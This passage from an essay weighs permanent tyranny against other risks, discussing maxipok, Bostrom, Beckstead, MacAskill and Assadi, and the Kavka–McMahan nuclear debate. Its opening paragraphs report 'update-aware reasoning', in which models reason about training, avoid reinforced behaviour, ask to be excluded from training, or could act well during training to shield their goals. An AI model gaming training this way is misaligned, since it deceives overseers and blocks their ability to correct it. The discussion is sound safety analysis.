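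Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". In their examples, the model seemed to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training would not change its goals, and then pursue them afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more common. OpenAI had found that by the end of such training, a model's reasoning could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested.

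OpenAI has also reported update-aware reasoning in one of its internal models, so such reasoning is not unique to one company's model. Its effect on behaviour varied. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, sometimes considered that effect and went ahead anyway, and in some cases asked for its outputs to be left out of training.

Other evidence concerns how traits spread and persist when developers train new models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make particular traits more common, and tests it on several models. Traits clearly shift, and researchers are still learning why. But Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. Values could therefore persist through many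 generations of AI without any model trying to preserve them or anyone intending it, even though developers regard their own guidelines as provisional. OpenAI, for example, aims to look no more than three months ahead in its guidelines.

A forum post, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, distinguishes between knowing the consequences of an action and giving them weight when acting. A model may be able to explain why something is harmful and still do it near the end of a long task. Even with a perfect memory of the constitution, an AI guardian would still have to apply it reliably after years of work on other problems.

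None of this comes close to testing a claim about centuries. These models are new, and their developers keep changing them on purpose. A regime that wanted permanence would instead freeze a model's weights, so that they would not drift, and keep restoring the model. Nobody has observed whether a large institution of such systems could keep learning for hundreds of years and still be corrected by its original copy.

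The recent findings bear more directly on whether anyone could choose the right model to freeze. If a model can work out which answers will protect its goals from training, its founders may be unable to distinguish a loyal guardian from one that only acts loyal until training ends. If they chose the wrong one, every backup would contain it, and each later check against the original would restore its goals.

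## Whether permanence should decide which risks come first

If a regime could keep itself in power for millions of years, even a small chance of one would be worth worrying about. People who say this may mean that permanence makes a tyranny worse, because it has more victims and nobody can correct the mistake. Or they may mean that permanence makes a tyranny different in kind, so people should reduce any risk of a permanent one before addressing tyrannies that would end. The arguments about duration and correction support the first claim, but they don't establish the second, which is much stronger.

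### A tyranny that ends after 10,000 years

Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, and each year is worth 100 units in a free society and −20 under a harsh tyranny. Compared with a free future, a permanent tyranny reduces the future's value by 120 units a year, or 120 million in total. A tyranny that gives way to a free society after 10,000 years reduces it by 1.2 million. If that 10,000-year regime ruled eight billion people at a time, each living 80 years, about a trillion people would live and die under it. But the loss is only 1.2% of what the future could have been worth, far short of both of Greaves's thresholds for an existential catastrophe. Ord would presumably call it a dark age.

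If permanent harms were worse in kind than temporary ones, it would be better to accept the 10,000-year regime for certain than to run a one-in-a-billion risk of the permanent one. That is very hard to believe. On these numbers, 10,000 years of tyranny for certain is exactly as bad as a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, so if the chance is below 1%, people should prevent the 10,000-year regime instead. We would expect a trade-off like this if the two harms differ only in degree.

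A regime like the one in Greaves's escape-hatch case has a 1% chance of ever ending, so the expected loss is at least 99% of the loss from a regime with no escape. If "permanent" strictly means that a regime cannot end, it excludes both this regime and the 10,000-year one, although this one is about a hundred times as bad. It would probably exclude every real regime, since nobody can build one that has no chance of failing. A looser definition could include any regime that is very unlikely to end, but someone would have to choose a cutoff, and the harm doesn't change abruptly at any cutoff.

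Permanence does make a difference in kind to how people can prepare. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that trial and error doesn't work for existential risks, because nobody gets to learn from the error. The people who drafted West Germany's constitution after the war could study how Hitler had taken power. Nobody could do the same after a tyranny that never fell, and probably nobody would after one with a 1% chance of falling. This is a good reason to start prevention early, before there is much evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the harm incomparably worse.

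### Bostrom's rule

The best-known argument for giving permanent losses priority comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about advancing technology quickly, even though each year of delay in settling space loses the vast number of happy lives that space could support. If civilisation could last a billion years and would produce the same value in each, raising the chance of getting that future by one percentage point would be worth as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years. He wrote that for utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

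The argument supports a rule of thumb called maxipok, which Bostrom had already proposed in 2002. Under this rule, people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't distinguish between extinction and permanent tyranny, which both count as failures, or between a merely decent future and a wonderful one.

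In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, the philosopher Beckstead (2013) objected that if the distant future matters as much as Bostrom's reasoning implies, then so does any lasting change to how it goes, and preventing an existential catastrophe is only the most extreme example. Smaller examples could include the US Constitution, which might easily have been a different document and is now hard to change. Beckstead agreed that preventing extinction would be better than making the future one millionth better. That makes extinction the bigger problem, but work on it may not achieve more, because that also depends on how hard each problem is and how many people are already working on it.

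Bostrom replied, in a response Beckstead printed with the post, that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts only to "do what is best" and has achieved "perfect sterility". He added that many lasting changes for the worse already count as existential catastrophes. He thought the concept of existential catastrophe was most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if many futures in between are about equally plausible. He suggested that many civilisations, once good enough, would approach the best course over time.

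### Whether the future is all or nothing

MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy in *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026). Under Dichotomy, the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing people do can produce one in between. If that is true, people can improve the long run only by shifting probability from the nearly worthless futures to the highly valuable ones.

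MacAskill and Assadi divide the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity does avoid it, counting catastrophe as zero. Let x stand for the action and b for a baseline in which the same time or money goes to waste. The gain in expected value is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term of the sum comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second comes from making the surviving future better. Maxipok leaves out the second term, which is safe if that term is always tiny.

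Their main counterexample is a world in which terrorists could soon build a biological weapon that kills everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and make every later period 5% less valuable. With a free future worth 100, the gain is

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

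so the government does more harm than good. Maxipok recommends it anyway, because a 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The government would be worth having only if it cost the future less than 1% of its value.

One defence of Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that decent civilisations tend to become excellent. The difficulty is that a world dictator might learn what is good and not care. A defender could answer that even selfish people run out of things to want for themselves. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, and a dictator who could satisfy every personal desire with a few of them might use the rest to do good, even if the preference for doing good was very weak. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to collect star systems. A dictator with moral aims might also have the wrong ones and, for example,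 fill the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

Another defence of maxipok is that goodness has an upper limit, and that it is fairly easy to get near it. If a hundred billion people were living happily and freely on a restored Earth, most of us wouldn't accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better, however good it was. Perhaps, then, nearly every future without a catastrophe is close to the best. But badness doesn't seem to have a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If it has none, some permanent tyrannies are vastly worse than others, and making the worst ones milder could be among the best things anyone can do. MacAskill and Assadi add that if goodness had a low limit and badness had none, even a minuscule chance of a galaxy-sized hell could make human survival bad in expectation, which would not support maxipok.

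Another possible view is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, so a civilisation that misses it achieves almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they warn against inferring it from the fact that most *possible* uses of matter are worthless. Most possible arrangements of metal aren't working cars, but General Motors produces working cars because it aims to. The view depends on how much better the best use is than the other uses that future people are likely to choose.

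Even if the best use is that much better, different groups might divide space. If a group that makes the best use of its resources holds 30% of the star systems, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. Raising that share to 31% would make the future better without preventing any catastrophe. This reply works best with only a few groups. With thousands, their mistakes might average out, and it would be hard for anyone today to change the average much.

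MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody should be confident about these questions. If there is a 50% chance that futures are all or nothing and a 50% chance that their value varies smoothly, there is a real chance of a future in the middle. They acknowledge that Dichotomy, the all-or-nothing view, could still dominate the calculation if it would make the best futures enormously better. But the same reasoning would favour still more extreme theories over Dichotomy, without end, which is the problem of fanaticism again.

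Some people would instead defend maxipok by saying that only an existential catastrophe has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that if even global dictatorships fade away, this argument supports keeping civilisation going and not worrying about permanent tyranny at all. They also reject the premise, and think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They recommend working on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These might include deciding what rights digital minds have and who may claim resources in space.

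The strongest criticism of their paper is that it attacks a version of the rule that few people held. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page of his EA Forum writing, points out that Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer, so one counterexample isn't enough to discard it. Critics need to show that people would do better with another rule. He also offers a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which *most* of the things that could get locked in, and that would predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes, would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves. He allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

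This weaker claim is plausible for worldwide tyranny, because rulers who can permanently decide what everyone does with the future will probably waste most of it unless their values are very good. It is less plausible for milder arrangements, like a world government that is somewhat too strict but leaves people free to argue and experiment. Maxipok also has a practical advantage, because it is much easier for governments with opposed values to agree not to end the world than to agree on what it should become. The 0.1% test does little to help them agree, and hardly anyone could tell whether a treaty would change the value of the future by 0.1% or 0.01%. Maxipok therefore seems a reasonable way to find the largest dangers, though it is a poor way to choose between remedies when one of them would itself be permanent.

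### Guarantees that never lapse

Hardly anyone thinks a permanent ban on slavery would be bad, which suggests that permanence is not bad in itself. Since 1949, Germany's constitution has forbidden any amendment that would abolish its basic principles of human dignity and democracy, and few Germans would call this tyranny by an earlier generation. MacAskill and Assadi accept that some lock-in may be good, and end their paper by advising people to avoid bad lock-ins and "improve any lock-ins that do occur".

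The danger of a permanent rule depends on what it fixes and how much. A permanent ban on slavery removes one option, mainly from people who would use it to take options away from others. A permanent legal code would settle thousands of questions, many of which nobody has thought through. If each clause had an independent 1% chance of being seriously mistaken, a code of a hundred clauses would have a 63% chance of containing at least one serious mistake.

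Even a narrow rule can need a lot of interpretation. If people learn to run minds on computers, someone will have to decide whether it is slavery to copy a mind, reset it every evening and put it back to work. A permanent guarantee needs a permanent interpreter, and one strong enough to enforce the ban on everyone might be strong enough to do much else. The German guarantee is safer in this respect because the constitution's last article lets the German people replace the whole document by a free decision. The guarantee therefore binds parliaments but does not bind the nation forever.

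The usual objection to good lock-in is that few people can be trusted to choose what to make permanent. Forethought wants responsible, humble and morally motivated people to design any permanent institution, not ideologues or would-be dictators. But ideologues generally believe they are morally motivated, and humble people are less likely to seek the power to bind everyone else forever. The introduction to a February 2026 interview with MacAskill, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, also warns of "baking in errors we can't yet see".

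One test is whether parties who disagree about almost everything else would all agree to the rule, even if their opponents were to interpret it. A ban on slavery would probably pass today, while a state religion or a particular economic system would not. But in 1750, the most powerful governments in Europe might have agreed that slavery was acceptable, so the test is worth little unless the people who would suffer under a rule also have a say in it. Where that isn't possible, delaying the decision seems better. For example, MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

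### When safety requires a world government

Preventing extinction and preventing tyranny sometimes call for opposite policies. Caplan warns that fear of doom could be used to justify a world government that would make tyranny permanent. A government that promises to save everyone from plague or climate disaster can ask for almost any power, and its critics will seem reckless.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, supports the opposite conclusion. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default devastates any civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from ordinary materials. To survive such a discovery, the world might need very intensive surveillance of everyone and a global authority able to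 stop any country that refused to cooperate. Bostrom doesn't claim that the urn contains a black ball, and he recognises that a government could abuse these powers. But if he is right about what safety could require, the protection would closely resemble the regime Caplan fears.

Permanence helps settle some of these cases. Bostrom defines "devastation" as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of world output for over a decade. That would be the worst disaster in history, but humanity could recover from it. If a world government would prevent only disasters of this kind, and has even a modest chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, it could easily be worse than the disasters it prevents.

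If the weapon could kill everyone, the answer depends on the probabilities. Caplan guesses that a world with one country would have a 25% chance of a totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years. Suppose that one in ten of those governments would be practically permanent, and that a permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. The risk of permanent tyranny is then 2.5%, so a world government is worth having only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. In MacAskill and Assadi's example it cuts the risk by one point, which isn't enough. If the weapon gave humanity a 20% chance of dying out, even a rather dangerous government might be the better choice.

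People often don't have to choose between these extremes. An international agency could inspect laboratories that handle dangerous viruses without controlling newspapers, courts or elections. McMahan similarly argued that giving up nuclear weapons would be better than the American policy of the time, but that some other policy might be better than both. His example was minimal deterrence, in which a country keeps only the smallest arsenal that would reliably deter a nuclear attack.

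### Two rules for choosing between disasters

McMahan's case for disarmament relied on the rule that one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. The increase in probability must not be significantly greater than the decrease, and the policy's other bad effects must not outweigh the benefit. In his argument, nuclear war was the very bad outcome and Soviet domination was the less bad one.

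The philosopher Gregory Kavka had defended a different rule, the disaster avoidance principle. It applies when people can't put reliable numbers on how likely or how bad the outcomes are, but can confidently rank them on both. Kavka held that they should then choose the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. He thought this favoured keeping nuclear weapons, even though keeping them made the worse of the two disasters more likely.

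The rules can disagree, as these invented figures show.

| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the weapons | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Give them up | 1% | 12% | 13% |

McMahan's rule favours giving up the weapons, since this cuts the risk of war by 9 points and raises the risk of domination by only 10. Kavka's principle favours keeping them, because the total risk is 12% with them and 13% without them. McMahan replied that Kavka hadn't shown that deterrence gives the lower total. The totals also include the smaller risks of domination under deterrence and war after disarmament, so it isn't enough to show that domination after disarmament is more likely than war under deterrence. If the risk of domination under deterrence were 4% instead of 2%, the total for keeping the weapons would be 14%, and Kavka's principle would also favour disarmament.

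Kavka conceded that if nuclear war were likely under deterrence, avoiding all disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope", and avoiding the worst one would matter more. McMahan conceded that if disarmament would make Soviet domination almost certain, it might be rational to keep the weapons even where his rule favours giving them up. A country that disarmed in that position would lose its last real chance of escaping both disasters.

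Permanence changes how these rules work. Suppose that a policy cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point and raises the risk of permanent tyranny by two. Let X be the loss from extinction and Y the loss from the tyranny, each compared with a free future. The policy pays only if

0.01 × X > 0.02 × Y

so the tyranny has to be less than half as bad as extinction. If extinction loses 100 a year, life under the regime must be worth more than 50 a year, or over half as much as life in a free world. The harsh tyranny loses 120, and even the mediocre permanent world, worth 10 a year, loses 90. The policy is a bad one in both cases. If other species or aliens would replace humanity and recover three-quarters of the value, extinction loses only 25, and the tyranny would have to lose less than 12.5. But if the tyranny would end after 10,000 years, it is only 1.2% as bad as extinction on the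 earlier numbers, and the policy is excellent.

McMahan's rule doesn't support this policy, because two points is significantly more than one. It doesn't rule the policy out either, because the rule covers only when a policy is better, not when it isn't. McMahan also expected Soviet rule to end eventually. If a tyranny is permanent and bad enough to be worse than extinction, the two outcomes swap places in his rule, which then supports policies that make tyranny less likely and extinction slightly more likely. Anyone who uses the rule has to decide first which outcome is worse.

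Kavka's principle rules out the policy because the total chance of disaster rises by a point, and it would do so even if the tyranny were mild. Maxipok works much the same way, except that only existential catastrophes count as disasters, so the result depends on where the threshold is. Suppose the permanent regime would be worth 30 a year, a loss of 70. At Greaves's 50% threshold, that is an existential catastrophe, and maxipok rules out the policy. At her 90% threshold it isn't, so only the lower risk of extinction counts, and maxipok favors the policy. The expected gain is 1 and the expected loss is 1.4 at either threshold. When we can estimate even roughly how bad each outcome would be, it is better to use those estimates than to sort outcomes into disasters and everything else.

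### People living under tyranny now

People in labour camps today could reasonably object to ranking risks by permanence. It makes the regime that imprisons them seem to matter very little compared with a permanent one that may never exist, because theirs will almost certainly fall one day. But a prisoner who dies in the thirtieth year of a fifty-year tyranny never sees it end, so for that prisoner it might as well have been permanent.

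The arguments for giving permanent risks priority also leave out part of what is wrong with the prisoner's treatment. In a conversation about the astronomical waste argument, Beckstead says the discussion will look at the good people can do from an impartial perspective and set aside justice, virtue and duty. That is a fair way to limit a discussion. But a government that sells surveillance equipment to the regime has a duty to the prisoner that it doesn't have to someone who might be born in 500,000 years, and comparing totals can't show this difference.

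One answer is that a person who suffers in a camp today matters exactly as much as one who suffers in the year 300,000, and the future gets more attention only because it could contain so many more people. Suppose a charity can either free 10,000 prisoners for certain or reduce the chance of a million-year tyranny by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years, that tyranny would have 100 trillion victims, so the reduction would spare 100,000 people on average, which is ten times as good as freeing the prisoners. But nobody can estimate such a tiny effect to within a factor of ten, and if the true figure is one in 100 billion, freeing the prisoners is ten times as good instead. The prisoners can therefore have a strong claim even if only the number of victims matters.

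The same work can also often help both groups. MacAskill and Assadi list whether today's most powerful countries stay democratic among the questions that could affect the future indefinitely, and people who defend courts and newspapers in those countries protect the living as well. If Caplan is right that officials lose faith in tyranny when they can see freer countries, each country that becomes free makes the remaining tyrannies a little less secure. But the overlap isn't complete. A small, poor dictatorship that will never influence the rest of the world can be as cruel as any other, and a donor who cared only about permanence would have almost no reason to help its people.

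Bostrom's rule applies to people when they are acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he doesn't claim that this should be their only concern. So someone can give part of their money to reducing the risk of permanent tyranny and part to helping refugees, without having to show that helping refugees will affect the distant future.

The objection is hardest to answer when protecting the future would mean harming people now. For example, a government might support a dictator abroad because he promises to control dangerous technology, and justify this by assuming that the regime will be temporary. The people under that regime would suffer for a benefit that is uncertain and goes almost entirely to others. Supporting the dictator could also harm the future it was meant to protect, since the surveillance and loyal police that keep the technology under control might also keep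 the regime in power.
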